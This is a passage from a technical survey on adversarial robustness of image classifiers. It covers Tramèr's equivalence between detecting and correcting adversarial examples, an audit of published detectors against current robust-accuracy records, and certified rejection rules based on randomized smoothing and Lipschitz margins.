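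For example, suppose that inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at 10, and that the detector accepts only points within 1 of either. An attacker who starts at 0 and moves by at most 8.8 cannot reach the points accepted as B, which begin at 9. The same holds in the other direction, so the detector is robust at ε = 8.8. If the attacker moves the A input to 4.4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches everything within 4.4 of that point, from 0 to 8.8. The only accepted points in that range are between 0 and 1, and they belong to class A, so the classifier correctly returns A. At 5, the search would run from 0.6 to 9.4 and find accepted points of both classes. The theorem doesn't cover this case because 5 is more than 4.4 from both original inputs.

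The search is easy on a line but infeasible for images. With ε = 8/255, it has to cover changes of up to 4 brightness steps in either direction for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient descent can look for an accepted image but may miss one that exists. The construction is therefore useless as a practical classifier, but it matters because it needs no retraining and no more training data than the detector did.

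### The parallel with error-correcting codes

A similar rule holds when sending data over noisy channels. Suppose a sender repeats every bit five times, so that the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. If noise flips one to four bits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can tell that something went wrong. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, which is the right one only if noise flipped at most two bits. For example, 11110 could be 11111 with one error or 00000 with four. The code can therefore detect up to four errors but correct only up to two.

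In Tramèr's analogy, ordinary images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the noise. Searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts corresponds to looking for the nearest valid message. The designer of a code can choose valid messages that are far apart and quick to search, but ordinary images were not chosen that way. There is also no list of valid images, only a detector that can make mistakes in recognising them.

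### From a robust classifier to a slow detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 can be given a detector that rejects any input if the classifier labels a nearby point differently, a rule that Chen and colleagues later tested in practice. If the detector checks every point within ε/2 of the input, the system's robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The more general theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the same result when α is 0 and δ is one half.

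Suppose the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x and classifies it correctly. An attacker also cannot find an x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts and misclassifies. For the detector to accept such an x̂, the classifier would have to return the same wrong class everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to assign it both the right class and the wrong one, which is impossible.

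On the line, a classifier that returns A below 5 and B above 5 is robust at distance 4.4. The detector built from it rejects every point from 0.6 to 9.4, including the point an attacker reaches by moving 8.8 from either original toward the other.

Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between x and x̂. Such a point always exists under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, but not under every distance. If x and x̂ were the only possible inputs and lay exactly ε apart, a classifier could get x right and x̂ wrong and still be robust at ε/2. The detector would then accept both inputs, including the misclassified x̂.

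Converting a classifier into a detector also lowers accuracy on clean images, which converting a detector into a classifier doesn't. The new detector classifies a clean image correctly only if the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of it. With a perfect search, a detector built from the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard would have a robust accuracy with detection of 75.28% at 16/255. Its accuracy on clean images would also be 75.28%, compared with the classifier's 93.6%.

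The theorems also carry known limits on classifiers over to detectors. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high accuracy on ordinary inputs must have at least a certain robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same ordinary accuracy must then have at least that robust risk with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

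### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors, two of which had results on two datasets. Few of the papers reported a robust accuracy with detection. Where they gave error rates for a fixed threshold, Tramèr used the bound

robust risk with detection ≤ false alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate.

A system fails on an image only if it rejects the untouched image, misclassifies it, or accepts an attacked version and gets it wrong. The sum of these three error rates is an upper bound on the failure rate, but it counts some images more than once, so the papers' real claims may be even stronger than the converted ones. The bound needs rates at a particular threshold, so it cannot be computed from a ranking score alone, which is the main result reported for many of the out-of-distribution detectors.

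A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues illustrates the conversion. On CIFAR-10, its ordinary error rate was 5%. Against adaptive ℓ2 attacks of size up to 4.0, it missed at most 19% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 20%. These three rates add up to at most 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. That implies a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy against attacks of size up to 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

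The results for Miller and colleagues' 2019 CIFAR-10 detector imply an even higher figure, a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This in turn implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best known robust accuracy for changes of that size was 30%.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best known, usually by a wide margin. The exceptions were a detector by Roth and colleagues, which implied 66% robust accuracy when the best known was 79%, and one by Jha and colleagues, which implied 30% when the best known was 55%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Tramèr used their reported miss rates as though no better attack existed, which probably explains most of the implausible figures.

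In one case, the implied classifier can be shown to be impossible without comparing it to other classifiers. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, with ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. If two images of different digits are less than 8.9 apart, the image halfway between them is within 4.45 of both. The implied classifier would have to give that image both labels, which no classifier can do.

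These results are implausible, but that does not disprove them. Tramèr says that either the designers made a huge breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or their results are wrong. He compares this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb for spotting false mathematical breakthroughs, which is to be suspicious when a method would prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss. Attackers had already broken several of the 14 detectors.

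### The audit with the classifiers of 2026

The audit's comparison figures date from 2021, and classifiers have improved since. On the leaderboard that Bunzel surveyed in 2026, the best robust accuracies, besides the 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, are:

- 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5
- 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255
- 62.12% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at ℓ∞ 4/255.

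All four records come from a 2024 method called MeanSparse, and the leaderboard lists no newer models.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) give more recent figures in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, including some at the smaller budgets that the audit needs. They adversarially train classifiers on up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and also train each classifier's internal activity to resemble the generator's. Their best CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 91.74% at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255, where it doesn't beat the leaderboard's record. On ImageNet, their best result at 2/255 is 67.48%.

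Most of the audit's halved budgets are unusual, and these sources give no figures for them, but a bound is often enough. An attacker with a budget of 10/255 can do everything that an attacker with 8/255 can, so no classifier is more robust at 10/255 than at 8/255. The table applies this reasoning to eight of the audit's results.

| Detector | Test and budget ε | Accuracy with detection implied by its results | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 | Best classifier at ε/2 now | Still implausible? |
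|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | at most 87% | Probably |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | at most 87% | Yes |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | about 92% | Yes, but less so |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75% | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75% | Yes |
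| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | at most 62% | Yes |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% | at least 67% | No |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% | at least 56% | Probably not |

In the case of Miller and colleagues, the 87% bound leaves room for doubt because it comes from a test at a distance of 0.5, about a third of the 1.45 needed. But the best robust accuracy at 1.45 would need to have risen from 30% to 75% in five years. At ℓ∞ 2/255, the best robust accuracy rose only from 85% to about 92%.

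The bounds for Lee and Li are generous, because robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. The most robust classifier would presumably also do much worse at 13/255, the distance that matters for Li's detector, than at 8/255.

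Progress on ImageNet has removed the audit's objection to Ma and Liu's results, and probably its objection to those of Xu and colleagues. Ma and Liu's results imply a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at a distance of 1/255, and Huang and colleagues reach 67.48% at twice that distance. For Xu and colleagues, the relevant ℓ2 distance is 0.5. One of Huang's networks is 76.86% accurate on clean images and 55.81% accurate at an ℓ2 distance of 2.0, and linear interpolation between those figures gives about 72% at 0.5.

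A detector that passes the check may still be easy to evade. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results implied 43% robust accuracy, while the best classifier had 36%. Newer classifiers may well have closed that gap, in which case the detectors would now pass. Yet Carlini and Wagner evaded both detectors in 2017.

Applying the check to newer papers also takes care. Yun and colleagues combined their detector with adversarially trained classifiers and attacked both together. They report that the detector raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%, and another's from 6.84% to 77.44%. The second gain would be especially remarkable, since that classifier had little robustness on its own. But their measure seems to leave out false alarms. They approximate robust accuracy by adding the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right to the share of the rest that the detector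 catches. A detector that rejected everything would score 100% on that formula, so false alarms must be subtracted before the figure is comparable to Tramèr's.

### Certified detectors and certified classifiers

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison because stronger attacks cannot overturn them. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes.

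| Detector's budget ε | Certified accuracy with detection at ε | Certified accuracy of the classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures are within two points of each other, so in this comparison the reject option roughly doubled the distance a proof could cover at a given accuracy. The detector is also fast, unlike the one in Tramèr's construction.

The theorems do not imply this agreement. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every image within the budget, so a slow classifier with better certificates than a fast one would not be surprising. A certified detector well above 39% would therefore have been less suspicious than an empirical detector with a similar lead. Tramèr sees the match as support for the view that, with current techniques, detection is about half as hard as classification, but the match involves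 only one pair of methods at two budgets.

### Whether extra computing time makes classifiers more robust

The audit assumes that giving classifiers unlimited time to classify each input would not make them much more robust, which Tramèr did not prove. The assumption is necessary because a detector's results imply only a slow classifier, whereas the records come from fast ones. If the assumption is false, a slow classifier that reaches 75% where fast ones reach 30% would not be surprising.

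Tramèr defends the assumption by arguing that robustness seems to depend more on data than on computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in one artificial task, making a classifier robust takes more training examples than making it accurate, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The network therefore has enough capacity to withstand the attacks, but its robustness doesn't fully carry over to new images.

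*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out learning a fast detector for such a task, because the detector would imply only a slow classifier. Tramèr calls such tasks unnatural and argues that classifying photographs is different, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be able to do it.

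Several defences already spend extra time on each input. Diffusion purification, for example, uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. This is roughly what Tramèr's slow classifier does when it replaces a rejected image with an acceptable one nearby. *NADD* (2026) describes a version of diffusion purification that beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack but did worse against projected gradient descent adapted to the defence's randomness. Robustness is measured against the strongest attack, so these results don't show a gain. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested a range of defences that do extra computation at test time and found that none improved on fixed classifiers under adaptive attack.

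The best evidence that such computation can help comes from outside classification. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task in which each question has a level and many valid answers. A valid answer to a question at level ℓ is another question at least √ℓ levels higher. Climbing the levels takes a long calculation that nobody can shortcut. An attacker with a copy of the trained model can feed the model its own answers until the questions reach a level that would have required more computation than went into its training, and there the model fails. Encryption hides the level of some questions, so the model cannot just reject the hard ones. But a defender who does more computing after the question arrives can continue the calculation far enough to answer it. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues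 prove that this defender withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget.

They do not prove such an advantage for classification, so Tramèr's assumption has been neither proved nor refuted. The link between detecting and correcting errors may also hold only for classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that the two are equivalent when there are few possible answers. It cites a proof that, for some tasks with many valid answers, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to answer it correctly.

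### Attacks without a true distance

The conversion from detector to classifier uses the triangle inequality, by which two successive changes of size ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε. Some common limits on an attacker break this rule. One example is the adversarial patch, a block of pixels that the attacker may change freely, such as a sticker on a road sign. Its size is the number of pixels in the block.

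Suppose an attacker covers a block of 50 pixels in the top left corner of an image, and the slow classifier's search then changes a block of 50 pixels in the bottom right corner. The result differs from the original in 100 pixels, but these don't fit in a single block of 100, because a block covering both corners would take up most of the image. A detector that is robust to any block of 100 pixels might therefore get this image wrong. The theorem applies if the attacker may change 100 pixels anywhere in the image, because the number of changed pixels is a true distance.

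The proof also does not apply when the attacker can submit any input, because it relies on halving the limit on how far the attacker can change an original input, and such an attacker has neither an original input nor a limit.

### The value of doubling the distance

Even if the argument is right, a reject option that doubles the distance a system can withstand may be well worth having. The small network with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. With a perfect search, a detector built from the 8/255 version would have a robust accuracy with detection of 46.95% at 16/255, more than twice the classifier's, but its accuracy on clean images would also be 46.95%.

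A practical system cannot reject that many ordinary images, so it has to search a smaller radius and gives up part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chen and colleagues searched a radius of only 1.4 brightness steps, while Tramèr's construction would search 4. Their best system reached 57.1% with detection, about eight points more than the classifier alone.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used Tramèr's construction to build a defence. Their system trains on all the unlabelled test inputs, including the attacked ones, before classifying any of them. It then rejects any input that is close to one it would classify differently. In their analysis, if some classifier could withstand changes of up to 2ε, training on the test inputs can handle attacks of up to ε without rejection and up to 3ε with it.

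The proof uses a point a third of the way from x to x̂. If the classifier gives the right class everywhere within a third of the attacker's budget of that point, and a single class everywhere within that distance of x̂, the two regions touch, so both must have the right class. If the classifier's outputs near x̂ differ, the system rejects x̂. But the system isn't given x, so it must search for a classifier that meets the requirement for every possible x, and it may not find one.

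On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Palumbo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training, 63.4% with rejection added, and 73.9% for the full system. The gain from rejection alone is uncertain because, in a separate comparison of attacks, they report only 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection.

They also note that 73.9% is below 79%, the best robust accuracy at 4/255 in Tramèr's audit, and take this as a sign that their test is reliable. But 79% is only the record from 2021, not a theoretical upper bound as they call it, and a fair bound for their small network would probably be lower. The theorem also assumes a fixed detector, whereas theirs changes with the inputs it receives.

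If a detector's performance depends on the classifier behind it, making the classifier more robust should improve detection. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by adversarially training a classifier against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Detection improved even though the detector stayed the same.

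## Using a robustness certificate as the rejection threshold

Tramèr's detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer anywhere nearby. A gradient search can miss such a point, whereas a certificate proves that none exists. A system can therefore compute each input's certified radius and reject the input if that radius is below the perturbation budget ε.

This rule rejects every successful attack within ε. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂, and the classifier gives x̂ a different class from x. Then x lies within ε of x̂ and has a different class, so the certified radius of x̂ must be below ε and the system rejects x̂. The check doesn't require x, because the certificate covers every point where x could be.

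The rule causes false alarms because it rejects every ordinary input within ε of a decision boundary, and every other ordinary input that the proof method is too weak to certify. An attacker can also force a rejection by moving an input close to a decision boundary.

### An early version for ReLU networks

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, stated this rule for ℓ∞ changes to ReLU networks. An exact proof would have to consider every combination of active and inactive units, which takes far too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter instead allow each unit a wider set of outputs than it can really produce. If a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3, the graph of its true output is flat at 0 until the input reaches 0, then rises in a straight line to 3. They allow any output in the triangle between this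 bent line and the straight line joining its two ends. The looser network can produce every output of the real one, so if the predicted class always has the highest score in the looser network, it also does in the real one.

Finding the worst case in the looser network is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly, but solving one for every image and class would be slow. Wong and Kolter instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's lead. Once the range of each unit is known, this takes one backward pass through a slightly modified network.

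They trained a network to make these bounds tight. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, it misclassified 1.80% of clean images, and the method failed to prove the true class safe for 5.82%. The 5.82% includes all the misclassified images, so the rule's false alarm rate is between 4.0% and 5.8%. On SVHN, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of at least 20% for changes of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps. With ordinary training, the proof failed for every image in both datasets, so the rule would have rejected every image that the network classified correctly.

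### What an accepted input may still be

An input that passes the rule may still be an attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that adversarial examples can also have certificates, because a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class. In their extreme example, a classifier gives every input the same class with the same confidence, so every input has a certificate even though most of the answers are wrong.

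This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers only attacks that change the classifier's answer and stay within ε. An image that the classifier already got wrong before any attack can pass, and so can an attacked image perturbed by more than ε.

The guarantee also depends on the distance measure. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.3 covers many ways of changing a few pixels a lot. But if the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate covers changes of only 0.3/√3072 to each, or about 1.4 brightness steps. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will expect more protection than this and neglect other security measures.

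### When half the radius is enough

Tramèr's construction checks only the points within ε/2 of an input. The matching rule for certificates rejects an input if its certified radius is below ε/2. The certified regions around two accepted inputs with different classes can't overlap, so the inputs must be at least ε apart, or more than ε apart if the certificates include the edges of their regions. So if the system accepts the original image, no attack within ε of it can succeed. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) call this property global robustness and build networks that have it.

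The half-radius rule gives up protection for images near a class boundary. Suppose ε = 0.3 and a correctly classified image has a certified radius of 0.05. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 may reach a point with a different class and a certified radius of up to 0.25. The half-radius rule accepts any point with a radius above 0.15, so it can let this attack through, while the full-radius rule rejects it.

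Whether this matters depends on what counts as a failure. Under Tramèr's definition, the image in this example was already a failure, because the half-radius rule rejects it even when it is unaltered. By that measure, the full-radius rule gains nothing over a certified classifier that never rejects. The full-radius rule accepts an unaltered image only if the answer provably stays the same throughout ε, and the classifier would already handle every altered version of such an image correctly. The half-radius rule does improve on that classifier, because it turns certified accuracy at ε/2 into robust accuracy with detection at ε.

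The full-radius rule makes more sense when a wrong answer is far worse than a rejection. For example, an intruder at a door with face recognition might deliberately start from a photograph that is hard to classify.

### Abstention in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for almost any network. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. It then uses the votes to calculate p₁, a lower bound on how often the winning class would be chosen if the voting went on forever, and p₂, an upper bound for the runner-up. The certified ℓ2 radius is

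r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

If p₁ is no higher than p₂, the formula gives no positive radius, and the votes don't establish which class would win. The standard procedure, by Cohen and colleagues, abstains in this case, though more votes can often resolve it. Rejecting every input with r below ε is much stricter, since it also rejects inputs with a clear winner but a small radius.

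The certificate is also probabilistic. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the user chooses the maximum probability that it fails. If the system draws new noise for each query, an attacker can submit the same image many times, and the small chances of failure add up.

The number of votes also limits the radius. With 512 votes and a failure probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that the winning class would get at least about 98.7% of votes in the long run. For σ = 0.25, the radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.55. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, by Rui Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), used 512 votes and the same σ. On ImageNet, its smoothing-based detector rejected 51% of clean images at ε = 0.5 and all of them at ε = 0.6, probably because of this limit.

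On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the same detector rejected 60% of clean images but caught only 53% of attacks. Attacks got through despite the proof that none can pass, because the certificate applies to the result of the vote and the attacks targeted the underlying network. An attacked image can fool that network even when the noisy vote still gives the right class with a large radius. The guarantee therefore holds only if the system returns the class that won the vote.

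### Training a network to classify or reject

The methods above add rejection to an existing classifier. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, train a single network to do both, by giving it an extra class a that means "reject". For a clean image of class y, they try to prove that for every wrong class k, everywhere within ε of the image,

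max(score of y, score of a) > score of k.

An attacker may then be able to turn the right answer into a rejection, but never into a wrong answer. An ordinary certified classifier must keep the score of the correct class y above that of a wrong class k everywhere, which is harder.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues bound the scores with interval bound propagation, which GOOD also uses to cap confidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes their training loss as a sum of three parts. One is the ordinary loss on clean images, and another is the worst-case loss when rejection doesn't count as a success. The third is the smaller of two worst-case losses, one for classifying the altered image correctly and one for rejecting it, so training can reduce whichever is easier to reduce.

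Researchers compute the robustness proofs around test images, whose true classes they know. This avoids the problem of not having the original image, and the deployed network runs fast because it doesn't need a certificate for each input. The proofs establish what share of test images no attack can turn into wrong answers, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a particular incoming image is safe.

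On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the network's error was 55.6% on clean images and provably below 63.63% under any attack. At 16/255, the figures were 66.37% and 67.92%. Attacks can therefore add little error, but the network already gets most clean images wrong. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result at 8/255 for SortNet, a later certified classifier without a reject option. SortNet provably classifies 40.39% of images correctly, so its provable error is 59.61%.

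The 2022 follow-up to the joint classifier and detector gives the network several reject classes instead of one. At first the network sent all the attacked images to only a few of these classes. A training penalty that spread the images more evenly across them raised the provable accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on clean images.

### Why the two margins cannot both be large

Rui Zhang and colleagues derive a rejection threshold from the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. Their proof uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. Let f(u) be the list of class scores for input u. A network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 distance if, for all inputs u and v,

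‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

If L is 1, moving the input by 0.3 moves the list of scores by at most 0.3.

Write q(u) for the margin at u. Suppose the classifier gives x the class y and gives the attacked version x̂ a different class j. The margin at x is at most the lead of y over j, since j scores no higher than the runner-up. Likewise, the margin at x̂ is at most the lead of j over y:

q(x) ≤ f_y(x) − f_j(x), and q(x̂) ≤ f_j(x̂) − f_y(x̂).

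Let d_j and d_y be the changes in the two scores between x and x̂. Adding the inequalities gives

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ d_j − d_y.

For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a + b)². Therefore

d_j − d_y ≤ √2 · √(d_j² + d_y²) ≤ √2 · ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ √2 · L · ε.

So the clean and adversarial margins add up to at most √2·L·ε. The attacker can gain a large margin in the wrong class only by starting from an image with a small margin in the right one.

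With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the sum of the clean and adversarial margins is at most 0.424. The clean margin is unknown but can't be negative, so the adversarial margin is at most 0.424. Rejecting every input with a margin of 0.424 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget.

If the operator knows that every ordinary input has a margin of at least 0.212, then no attacked input can have a margin above 0.212, so the operator can halve the threshold from 0.424 to 0.212 without letting any attack through. If only some ordinary inputs have that margin, the halved threshold still protects those. This is the half-radius rule again, and it recovers the factor of two in Tramèr's reduction theorem. An input with margin q in such a network has a certified radius of q/(√2·L), so margins of 0.424 and 0.212 correspond to radii of 0.3 and 0.15.

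### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The proof is valid only if L is at least as large as the network's true constant. A simple way to get a safe value is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. But if ten layers can each double a distance, this gives L = 1,024 and a threshold of 434 at ε = 0.3, which would probably reject everything. The layers rarely reach their maximum stretch on the same change, so the true constant may be far smaller, but finding it exactly is usually infeasible.

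Leino and colleagues therefore train networks to have a small bound. They give the network a rejection score, equal to the highest score that any competing class could reach relative to the predicted one after a change of the chosen size. If K_i is the Lipschitz constant of class i's score, j is the predicted class and r is the radius to certify, the rejection score is

the largest value of f_i + (K_i + K_j) · r over the other classes i.

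Suppose the two highest scores are 3 and 2 and both constants are 1. For a radius of 0.3, the rejection score is 2.6, which is below the top score of 3, so the network accepts the input. For a radius of 0.6, the rejection score rises to 3.2, and the network rejects the input. Training treats rejection as a wrong answer on every image, which pushes the network towards small constants and large margins. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues certified 63% of images as correct within an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. By the half-radius argument, the same network has a robust accuracy with detection of at least 63% at a radius of 3.16.

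Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's stretch with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make L too small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that an efficient estimation method used in training isn't guaranteed to be sound. It computes sound bounds separately after training, with a program whose correctness a computer has checked.

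### An unexplained gap in false alarms

Rui Zhang and colleagues tested their margin rule on SortNet, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each rule rejected. Both rules caught every successful attack.

| ε | Margin rule | Certified-radius rule on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
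| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

As printed, the certified-radius rule and the margin rule are the same. The first rejects an input if q/(√2·L) is below ε, and the second rejects it if q is below √2·L·ε. Both cut-offs on q are 0.424 at ε = 0.3, so both rules should reject the same images. The paper doesn't explain why the margin rule looks much better.

A likely cause is the choice of distance. The 2022 SortNet paper proves that the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ distance, not in ℓ2. Each unit sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. One score can rise by that amount while another falls by it, so the certified radius is half the margin, and the cut-off at ε = 0.3 is a margin of 0.6.

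If Rui Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 for the certified-radius rule and 0.424 for their own margin rule, the eight false alarm rates in the table rise almost steadily with the cut-off, from 10.5% to 100%. The one exception is a small drop from 59.0% at 0.6 to 58.5% at 0.707, which differences between the sampled images could explain. A halved threshold for the margin rule fits the table less well, because the margin rule at ε = 1.0 and the certified-radius rule at ε = 0.5 would then have the same cut-off, but their false alarm rates are 95.0% and 86.0%.

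If the choice of distance is the cause, the 31.5% doesn't come with a guarantee. Changing a single pixel value by 0.3 moves the input by 0.3 in both distances. In a network with SortNet's guarantee, that change could raise one score by 0.3 and lower another by 0.3, so the two margins could add up to 0.6. A threshold of 0.424 could then miss an attack, even though it missed none in the tests. The certified false alarm rate at ε = 0.3 would be 59.0%.

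### Local estimates for ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so Rui Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each input. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming input z, looking within ε for a point z′ where the classifier changes its answer. It measures both margins relative to the class predicted for z, so q(z′) is negative if another class has overtaken that one. The estimate is

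L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε).

The detector uses z′ as a stand-in for the missing original and rejects z if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

The right-hand side equals q(z) − q(z′), so the Lipschitz estimate cancels out and the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when its own attack makes another class score at least as high as the predicted one. This is essentially the rule of Chen and colleagues, with a search radius equal to the full budget.

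The second detector also moves z for ten steps in the direction that raises its margin, then measures the distance from z to the resulting point, called the local centroid. An attacked image starts near a class boundary and tends to be further from its centroid than a clean image. This detector uses the centroid, z′ and another local estimate of L in a similar inequality. The algebra shows that it also rejects every input whose answer the defender's attack has changed, and it may reject others.

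The table shows the centroid detector's results on a standard CIFAR-10 network and on the same type of network after adversarial training with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. The attacks targeted only the classifier.

| ε | False alarms, ordinary network | False alarms, adversarially trained | Detection rate, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 99.2% |
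| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 99.6% |

The detection rate on the ordinary network was 100% at all four budgets, but these budgets are small. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 of an image's 3,072 values by one brightness step each.

The simpler detector's false alarm rate is the share of clean images that its own attack can flip. Adversarial training makes images harder to flip, so it lowers false alarms without any change to the detector. But both detectors missed some attacks on the adversarially trained network. The simpler one caught 92.0% to 98.4% of attacks, depending on the budget, compared with 100% on the ordinary network.

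Halving the search radius would also reduce false alarms. The simpler detector rejected 29.5% of clean images with a radius of 0.1 and 15.3% with a radius of 0.05. With a perfect search, the smaller radius would still protect every image that the system accepts in its original form against attacks of up to 0.1. It would not protect images that the system rejects in their original form. Rui Zhang and colleagues set out to reject every successful attack, which is presumably why they search the full distance.

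Results on ImageNet were better at the same ℓ2 budgets. With a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the centroid detector rejected 3.6% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 26.6% at ε = 1.0, while catching at least 99% of attacks. However, the same ℓ2 budget allows much less change per pixel on these larger images. False alarms were again a problem with ℓ∞ changes, even on CIFAR-10, where the detector rejected 90.5% of clean images at a budget of 2/255.

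The local detectors are much faster than the smoothing-based detector. On ImageNet, the simpler local detector took 0.19 seconds per image, compared with 3.76 seconds for the smoothing-based one.

### A certificate that depends on the missing original

A perfect search would catch every successful attack, because x lies within ε of x̂ and has a different class. A ten-step search may miss it. Rui Zhang and colleagues therefore call a detection certified only if the local estimate is large enough. For the simpler detector, the condition is

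L′ ≥ (q(x) + q(x̂)) / (√2 · ‖x̂ − x‖).

If this holds, the defender's attack has found a point where another class leads the predicted one by at least q(x), the clean image's margin, so the detector is guaranteed to reject x̂.

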